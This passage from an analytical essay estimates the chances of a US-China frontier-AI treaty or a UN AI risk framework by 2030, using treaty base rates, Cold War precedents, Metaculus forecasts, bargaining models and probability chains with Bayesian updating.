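States adopted three of the five texts, but the United States is not a party to any of them. Five cases are too few to justify a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 7, or 14%. That is a rough estimate of the chance that a global treaty project binds both the United States and China within a few years, given that states have already opened formal talks, which they have not done for frontier AI. The figure also depends partly on the current American government, which opposed several of these projects, and a later one could behave differently.

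The three adopted treaties took between about three and a half and five and a half years from formal start to adoption. If states opened talks on a frontier AI treaty in November 2027, Guterres's deadline, the same pace would bring adoption between 2031 and 2033. A treaty before 2030 would require a faster process.

### Fast treaties of the Cold War

Quicker ways exist, and the best-known examples come from the Cold War.

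| Treaty | Earlier attempts | Final talks | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Test-ban talks from 1958 | July to August 1963 | 2 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | UN declaration of principles, 1963 | June 1966 to January 1967 | 8 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | American proposal, 1967 | November 1969 to May 1972 | 4 months |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) treaty | Talks from 1981 to 1983 | March 1985 to December 1987 | 6 months |

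American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the test ban in Moscow in ten days, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hardest problem had been underground tests, which were difficult to distinguish from earthquakes, and the governments had argued for years over how many inspections a complete ban would therefore need. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving underground tests legal and banning only tests that each side could detect from a distance.

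The ten days of negotiation followed five years of work by diplomats, so when leaders decided they wanted a deal, the technical questions were familiar and drafts existed. Governments have not yet done comparable work together on frontier AI. An agreement like the one in 1963 would probably cover whatever the two powers can already observe about each other, such as very large data centres, and leave out what happens inside them.

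Only two governments had to agree to the two missile treaties, and only three to the test ban, so these treaties are a better reference class for a deal between Washington and Beijing than for a UN treaty. The Outer Space Treaty is a mixed case, because states negotiated it in a UN committee but it needed only five ratifications, including the American, Soviet and British ones. All four are also the successes that people remember. During the Cold War, the same powers talked for years about a complete test ban without agreeing on one.

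### The negotiations that are missing

Larger datasets do not solve this problem. The International Environmental Agreements Database, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell runs, lists more than a thousand multilateral agreements with their dates of signature and entry into force. It is a good source on how long a signed treaty takes to become law, but it omits proposals that governments never agreed on.

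Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose (2012) measured how long negotiations took for 88 regional trade agreements concluded between 1988 and 2009, and found that talks among more countries took longer. Their sample, too, is limited to talks that ended in a deal.

Suppose people call for treaties on 20 dangerous technologies, governments open talks on eight, and six of those talks succeed. A researcher who counts only negotiations finds a success rate of 75%. For a technology on which nobody has opened talks, the right starting point is 6 in 20, or 30%. It is lower once time has passed without talks, because keen governments would have started by then. The class of seven technologies above avoids part of this bias by measuring time from when people recognised each danger. But it still leaves out technologies that worried a few scientists and never came to diplomats' attention, which would be very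 hard to list.

### What forecasting platforms expect

Metaculus is a website where volunteers publish probabilities for future events, which the site combines. In March 2024 it opened the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". A similar question covers only whether the two countries will have signed one. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* shows early forecasts for this second question, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions, gives later figures for both.

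| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties | October 2024 (Metaculus) | 20% | 30% | 37% | – |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Both are parties | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |
| Both have signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Both have signed | Later in 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |

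With so few forecasters, one or two new people can move these numbers, but the two questions can be checked against each other. Countries normally sign a treaty before they are bound by it, so we can divide the chances that both are bound (16% and 25%) by the chances that both sign (26% and 40%). Both pairs imply that if the two countries sign a treaty by a given date, there is a better than 60% chance that both will be bound by it by then. That looks high if the treaty has to go through the Senate and more reasonable if a president can accept it alone.

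The hazard formula helps update an old forecast. The option for 2025 resolved on 1 January of that year, so "2030" presumably means by 1 January 2030. A 16% chance over the roughly four years from October 2025 corresponds to a rate of about 4% a year. At the same rate, the chance of a deal by 2030 would be 12% as of early December 2026, because less time is left. The forecasters expected the rate to fall to about 2% a year between 2030 and 2035. They may have thought that a deal would come early or not at all, or their figures may be too noisy to support any explanation.

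The same calculation applies to the question of whether a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members will exist before 2029. The forecast fell from 40% in October 2025 (listed beside the question *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck, 2023) to 35% among 86 forecasters in July 2026 (Metaculus, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*). The shorter time left would by itself have lowered the forecast to about 33%, so the forecasters had not become more pessimistic.

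In June 2026, 106 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 40% chance that the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. A smaller group had given a 50% chance that it will sign a treaty with China by 2040. These forecasts are hard to reconcile if people expect the treaty to cap computing power, though both could be right if it only monitored AI development.

Wording causes the same trouble in prediction markets. In May 2026 traders could bet on whether President Trump would announce an AI safety channel with China by 22 May, and the rules counted any announced dialogue on AI risk or governance. The price rose by about 94 cents to 100, according to Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, so traders had earlier put the chance at around 6%. The page for Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel?* lists seven traders and $72 in total bets, which is too little money for the 6% to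 mean much.

Smaller steps like that channel make better forecasting questions than a treaty because they resolve soon enough to test a forecaster's accuracy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters from Metaculus estimated whether confidence-building measures between the United States and China would succeed.

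There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasting a treaty on AI could resemble either task, so it is unclear whether to trust diplomats and arms-control experts over people who are simply good at forecasting.

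### Predicting a change of mind among leaders

Some forecasters think the important event comes before the negotiation. In a 2023 report on AI safety agreements, Oliver Guest called this event a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He estimated that the United States and China could negotiate an agreement about four years after such a moment, and gave it a 70% chance of taking legal force within six months of being agreed.

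A 2023 forecast gave a 44% chance that American policy elites had already reached a risk awareness moment, and a little over half that China's had. An agreement needs both, and the chance of that would be about 24% if the two were independent and could be as high as 44% if they always went together. The actual chance is probably in between, because an accident would frighten both governments, but each also has its own reasons to worry or not. The same forecast gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, mostly from senior legislators hearing directly about the danger and from serious incidents.

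It is very hard to say whether that 60% was right, because the definition refers to what has become possible, which nobody can observe directly. Leaders discussed losing control of AI at several summits in 2026, yet President Trump dismissed an AI takeover as a hoax. The original percentages also reflect one person's judgement, since the forecaster chose the weights for a list of considerations. Questions about behaviour would be easier to score, such as whether either government will propose a text with inspections by a given date, or whether a US Senate committee will vote for limits on training.

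Four years may also be the wrong delay for some agreements. The early-warning convention after Chernobyl took only five months. Guest had in mind a much deeper agreement, with bans on risky training runs and inspectors in data centres, which could easily take more than four years.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives language models and people the same questions about future events, so a model cannot have read the answers.

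In October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, already ahead of the typical member of the public. The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected from that trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In Metaculus's summer 2025 cup, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth against hundreds of people. Current models are much stronger, so the best are probably now about as good as skilled humans on questions that resolve within months.

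It is less clear whether this carries over to treaties. Many ForecastBench questions concern data series with long histories to extrapolate from, such as prices or counts of armed clashes. The Brier score can also penalize large relative errors on rare events only slightly. If the true chance of a treaty is 5%, a forecaster who answers 15% is wrong by a factor of three, but the error worsens the expected score by only 0.01. A model could make this error on every treaty question and still rank near the top.

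An older experiment gives a reason to check for this error. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) averaged the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these forecasts and those of 925 human forecasters. But the models were biased towards yes, with average forecasts above 50% although the outcomes were split almost evenly. Newer models may not have this bias. Anyone who uses one can easily test for it by asking for the probability that a treaty will be adopted and, separately, the probability that none will be, then checking whether the two add up to 100%.

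UN votes seem easier to predict, since governments vote in much the same way from year to year. Yueqing Liang and colleagues (2025) built a test from UN Security Council draft resolutions between 1994 and 2024, in which models predict how each member votes and whether a draft passes. Larger models generally did better. But the votes had already happened, so models may be reproducing some results from their training data. The Council also adopts most drafts that reach a vote, so a program that always predicted adoption would look accurate.

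A fair test would have a language model forecast future votes and compare its forecasts with the assumption that last year's result will repeat. On autonomous weapons, that assumption would have missed the October 2026 count by only seven votes, based on the 156 votes of 2025. A language model is useful here if it can do better, especially by naming in advance the governments that will change their votes.

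## Building one forecast from the parts

Researchers measured the accuracy of the bargaining models on EU laws and the Paris climate talks. Before applying the models to AI, a forecaster has to consider how closely AI talks resemble those cases.

### How AI differs from the test cases

| | EU laws | Paris climate talks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions | Experts report each government's view of a written proposal | 185 documents and interviews, with some gaps | General statements; no draft limit to react to |
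| Stable issues | The proposal sets them | A draft from February 2015 already set out options | Change as new models appear |
| Repeated dealings | The same governments make laws together all year | Yearly conferences since 1995 | Frequent at the UN, new between the US and China |
| Cost of failure | Often just the existing rule, sometimes much worse | High, since governments did not want another Copenhagen | Low for a government that likes the status quo |
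| Concentration of power | Spread over 15 or more governments | Sixteen main parties | Two countries have about 90% of the computing power, and about a dozen companies build the models |

How much each side would lose if talks failed matters most when choosing a method. The compromise model assumes that everyone gives way because a breakdown would hurt them all, and President Trump does not seem to believe that. CBS News reported that he said in September that the United States was leading China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he was not looking to open up its technology. The American position depends on what the president believes, even though Finke estimates the lead at only seven months. For a government that sees little harm in a breakdown, the model would predict a moderate treaty when the most likely result is no treaty.

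When one country holds most of the power, errors about its position matter most. Suppose influence follows computing power, so the United States has a weight of 75, China 15 and everyone else 10, and all care equally. On a scale of strictness, the United States wants 5 and everyone else wants 70. China's position is unclear because it called for restrictions on AI at the Security Council in September, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), but abstained on autonomous weapons. If China wants anything from 20 to 70, the compromise forecast is between 14 and 21. Uncertainty about China therefore makes little difference, but an American president who wanted 55 instead of 5 would raise the forecast by 37.5 points.

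The American position has changed before. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasts Washington's open opposition to global governance in 2025 with its stance under President Biden and in Trump's first term. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), the head of the American delegation said "we totally reject global governance of AI" at the summit in India in February 2026, but a day later the United States was among 86 countries behind the closing statement. The statement was voluntary, so a forecaster could reasonably record that Washington accepts soft law and rejects oversight, a distinction that a single score for "support for AI governance" would hide.

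In their Paris forecast, Sprinz and colleagues assumed that every domestic and transnational interest acted through one of their 16 parties. That assumption is harder to defend for AI, because companies own the models and know more about them than most governments do. A forecaster can still leave companies off the list of parties, but should then track what they ask of governments. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked in its comments on the Global Dialogue that the forum avoid "negotiated outcomes, consensus text, or prescriptive recommendations". If the large American developers began asking for a negotiated text instead, a forecaster would have reason to re-estimate the American position before the government announced any change.

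### Data on states' positions

Governments have produced many texts that a forecaster can use. The United Nations publishes transcripts of the July Dialogue, and IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the call for written submissions that preceded it. Someone still has to work out governments' positions on particular issues from these texts.

Several existing datasets measure something close to this. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found 95 countries with a national AI strategy and coded 74 national and three regional documents, leaving out those not written in English. A strategy describes what a government plans at home, which may differ from what it would accept in a treaty. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded American and Chinese government and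 company documents, and excluded international declarations to capture what each country tells its own public. A forecaster could use this coding to help check whether a diplomatic position is sincere. The database behind Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* records policy events by subject and type, but not what each state wanted.

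Speeches are better evidence of how much attention leaders give AI than of which rules they support. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches in the 2023 General Debate mentioned AI, up from two in 2017. According to Head Topics, the UN's technology envoy counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI in 2026, though he put the 2017 figure at three rather than two. These counts don't distinguish leaders who want inspections from those who fear missing out on the technology.

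UN votes can mislead even more. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and CNews 42.) The draft covers only non-military AI and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies, the EU that it tried to influence a separate UN process too early, and Canada that the procedure was wrong. Norway also voted against it, although Norway and Finland lead the call for control of frontier models. Treating the vote as a measure of strictness would wrongly group Norway with the United States and make North Korea, which co-sponsored the draft, look like a leading supporter of AI safety.

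A more useful dataset would have separate scales for compute limits, inspections, legal force and aid. Two people would code each government independently and record a range where its position is unclear. The dataset would still capture only stated positions. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that governments keep some of their preferences private and misrepresent others. Their paper is about testing AI systems that assist diplomats, but a bargaining model has the same problem.

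| Method | Data it needs | Do the data exist for AI? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto and procedural models | Ideal points, fallback, decision rule | Rules mostly known; ideal points only roughly | Misses a change in what leaders want |
| Compromise and Exchange Models | Position, influence and salience on each issue | Partly, from statements and submissions | Predicts a moderate treaty when none is likely |
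| Predictioneer's Game | The same, plus resolve | Resolve would be a guess | Very large errors if the guess is wrong |
| Models of incentives to join | Value of winning the race, risk of catastrophe | Surveys of researchers, but not of leaders | Small changes in the guesses reverse the result |
| Base rates | A list of similar cases | Yes, but few and disputed | Depends on which cases count |
| Experts and forecasting platforms | People who will answer a precise question | Yes, in small groups | Shared biases |
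| Language models | A precise question and recent news | Yes | Little record on treaties |

For now, the most useful parts are the veto model, base rates and averaged human forecasts. The compromise model will become more useful once negotiators circulate a draft with options that governments can accept or reject.

### Will UN members agree on a framework by November 2027?

A forecasting question should be worded so that two people who disagree about AI would resolve it the same way. Many official promises are too loosely worded for this. The White House promised an exchange on AI with China by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took as a reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. A question about whether the exchange took place could resolve either way, since the leaders mentioned AI there but neither government seems to have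 reported a separate session.

A usable question for the framework Guterres wants would be "By 30 November 2027, will the UN General Assembly adopt a text that sets out a framework for managing AI risks and tasks a named body, independent of AI developers, with assessing advanced models or states' safeguards?"

The text need not be binding, because Guterres did not ask for a treaty. The Assembly may adopt it by vote. A decision to start talks, a co-chairs' summary, a G20 pact or a sentence that merely welcomes independent oversight would not count. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, but a text containing only those would not count either.

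The chance that every step in a chain happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are illustrative. No step covers signature or entry into force, because a resolution needs neither.

| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: states agree by May 2027 to draft a framework | 30% | 15–45% |
| Text: a draft circulates by the end of June | 60% | 40–80% |
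| Adoption: the Assembly adopts some version by 30 November | 40% | 25–60% |
| Content: the adopted text includes independent oversight | 25% | 10–45% |
| All four | 1.8% | 0.2–10% |

States may not need a new mandate to discuss a framework. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs for 2027. They will already be consulting governments on "common understandings" and could include a framework in those talks. But Guterres is leaving, and his successor was still unknown when Guterres called for the framework, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

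The UN's last two rounds of drafting on AI took five to six months from first draft to adoption, so a draft has to exist by about June to meet the deadline. The United States could not block adoption alone, but adoption could come too late. The Russian draft passed in committee on 25 November and goes to the full Assembly in December. A framework on the same timetable would miss the deadline by a few weeks. The figure for oversight is low because earlier UN drafts lost their strongest duties.

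The low end of the range is the product of all the low figures, and the high end is the product of all the high ones. Without the requirement for oversight, the estimate would be about 7%. If the question were only whether states would begin discussions, a forecaster could reasonably give a probability well above 50%.

### Will a treaty limit frontier AI in both countries by the end of 2030?

The second question is "On 31 December 2030, will a treaty that limits the training or release of frontier AI models be in force for both the United States and China?" The question needs rules for borderline cases.

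| Case | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions | No | It appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and does not limit models |
| A binding agreement to report AI incidents | No | It requires warnings but sets no limit |
| An executive agreement that caps training compute | Yes | It binds the United States without a Senate vote |
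| A cap higher than any current training run | Yes | Otherwise someone would have to judge whether it has any effect |
| Compulsory testing before release | Only if developers may not release a model that fails | Testing alone sets no limit |
| A treaty that either country has left by the deadline | No | It would no longer bind both |

The question is about a limit rather than a pause because, as Finke notes, AI would keep improving under a compute cap through better data and algorithms.

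The two countries could reach such a treaty through the UN or directly with each other. These estimates are illustrative too.

| Step | UN treaty | Range | US–China treaty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate: talks on binding limits open by the end of 2028 | 10% | 4–20% | 11% | 5–25% |
| Text: negotiators agree on wording that includes a limit | 20% | 10–40% | 48% | 25–65% |
| Adoption by the conference or Assembly | 80% | 60–90% | Not needed | – |
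| Signature by both countries | 50% | 25–70% | 87% | 75–95% |
| Entry into force for both by the end of 2030 | 40% | 20–60% | 67% | 40–80% |
| All steps | 0.3% | 0.01–3% | 3% | 0.4–12% |

The UN figure for agreeing on a text may be too high, since recent global treaties took at least three and a half years from formal start to adoption. Two governments can work faster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

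### Two ways to get a chain wrong

One mistake is to leave out a route. A forecaster who used only the UN column would report 0.3%, but the two routes together give about 3.3%.

National laws could also limit frontier AI in both countries. They would not settle the treaty question, but they matter to anyone asking whether the models will face legal limits. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Suppose there is an 8% chance that both countries have similar limits in national law by 2030, and that half of the scenarios with a treaty include such laws. With a 3.3% chance of a treaty, and subtracting the 1.65% overlap, the chance of limits by either route is 3.3 + 8 − 1.65, or nearly 10%. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and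 colleagues, 2026) had local specialists check its findings. A forecaster could repeat that study and add the United States and China to see whether laws are converging.

The other mistake is treating linked steps as independent. The figures for a US–China treaty come from two scenarios, one in which something alarms both leaders enough to want limits, which has a 15% chance, and one in which nothing does.

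| Step | Leaders alarmed (15%) | Not alarmed (85%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open | 50% | 4% | 11% |
| Negotiators agree on a text | 60% | 20% | 26% |
| Both sign | 90% | 70% | 73% |
| It enters into force in time | 70% | 40% | 45% |
| All steps | 19% | 0.2% | – |

The overall chance is 0.15 × 19% + 0.85 × 0.2%, or about 3%. Multiplying the averages in the last column gives only 0.9%, which is too low because the opening of talks is evidence that the leaders are alarmed. If talks open, the probability that they are alarmed rises from 15% to 69%, and the chance of a text rises from 26% to 48%, the figure in the earlier table.

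Success at one step can also make another less likely. A strict text, for example, is harder to ratify and so less likely to enter into force. The number of steps also affects the forecast, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. If a forecaster splits one nearly certain step into three and gives each 80%, the estimate falls by about half. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

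### Combining the chain with a base rate

A base rate provides a check that does not depend on how the forecaster divided the steps. For the treaty, the seven dangerous technologies gave a rate of about 0.034 binding limits a year. Four years remain, but perhaps only two and a half are usable, because talks have to open first and ratification comes last. That gives a probability of 8%, or 3% at the slower rate since 1990.

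One way to combine two estimates is to average them as odds, where a probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p). If w is the weight on the chain, the formula is

combined odds = (odds from chain)^w × (odds from base rate)^(1 − w)

With equal weights, 3.3% and 8% combine to about 5%. Equal weights seem fair because the chain consists of guesses and the base rate comes from seven hand-picked cases. The Metaculus forecast works out to about 12% by the start of 2030, but it also counts treaties that only monitor AI.

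The base rate for the UN framework is much weaker. Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021, and states took three years to adopt one. In July 2023 he called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 (CNN, *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI*, 2023), but states missed that date. His advisers recommended a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and the Assembly created it within a year, but without oversight powers. None of the three proposals produced a framework with oversight within a year. Laplace's rule turns zero out of three into 20%, mostly because it adds an imaginary success. Giving that figure a quarter of the weight makes the combined forecast about 3%.

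### Which news should change the forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to change a forecast after an event. The forecaster estimates how much more likely the event would be if the outcome were coming than if it were not, then multiplies the odds of the outcome by that ratio. For example, if talks on binding limits are certain to open if there will be a treaty, and have a 12% chance of opening if there won't, the ratio is about 8. The other ratios below are rougher guesses.

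| Event | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **UN framework, starting at 3%** | | |
| The next Secretary-General repeats the deadline | 1.5 | 4% |
| The co-chairs circulate a draft that includes independent testing | 5 | 13% |
| The Dialogue of 3–4 May ends with no plan for a draft | 0.3 | 1% |
| **US–China limits, starting at 5%** | | |
| Both governments confirm that the incident channel works | 1.3 | 6% |
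| A laboratory loses control of a model, which causes serious damage | 3 | 14% |
| Talks on binding limits open | 8 | 30% |
| One power uses AI in a major cyberattack on the other | 0.7 | 4% |
| No such talks have opened by the end of 2028 | 0.3 | 2% |

A forecaster should not multiply all the ratios when several events share a cause. If an accident leads to talks a month later, the talks already reflect most of the accident's effect.

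### Scoring the result

On the Brier score, which squares a forecast's error, a forecast of 5% for the treaty scores 0.0025 if there is no treaty and 0.9025 if there is one. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when f equals p. The best strategy is therefore to report an honest probability.

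A single treaty question is a weak test of a forecaster, because the Brier score hardly separates a forecast of 5% from one of 0% when the event is rare. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more sharply. If the treaty did enter into force, forecasts of 5%, 1% and 0% would get logarithmic scores of −3.0, −4.6 and minus infinity, but Brier scores of 0.90, 0.98 and 1.

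The steps are easier to learn from because some resolve soon. By the end of May 2027 it will be clear whether states have agreed to draft a framework, and the estimate of 30% will score 0.09 if they have not and 0.49 if they have. Later steps can be scored only if the earlier ones happen, since an estimate of what follows a mandate doesn't apply without one. A forecaster can group similar estimates from many negotiations and check whether about three in ten of the steps given 30% took place. This takes patience, because with twenty independent steps, luck alone would often put the share anywhere between 20% and 40%.
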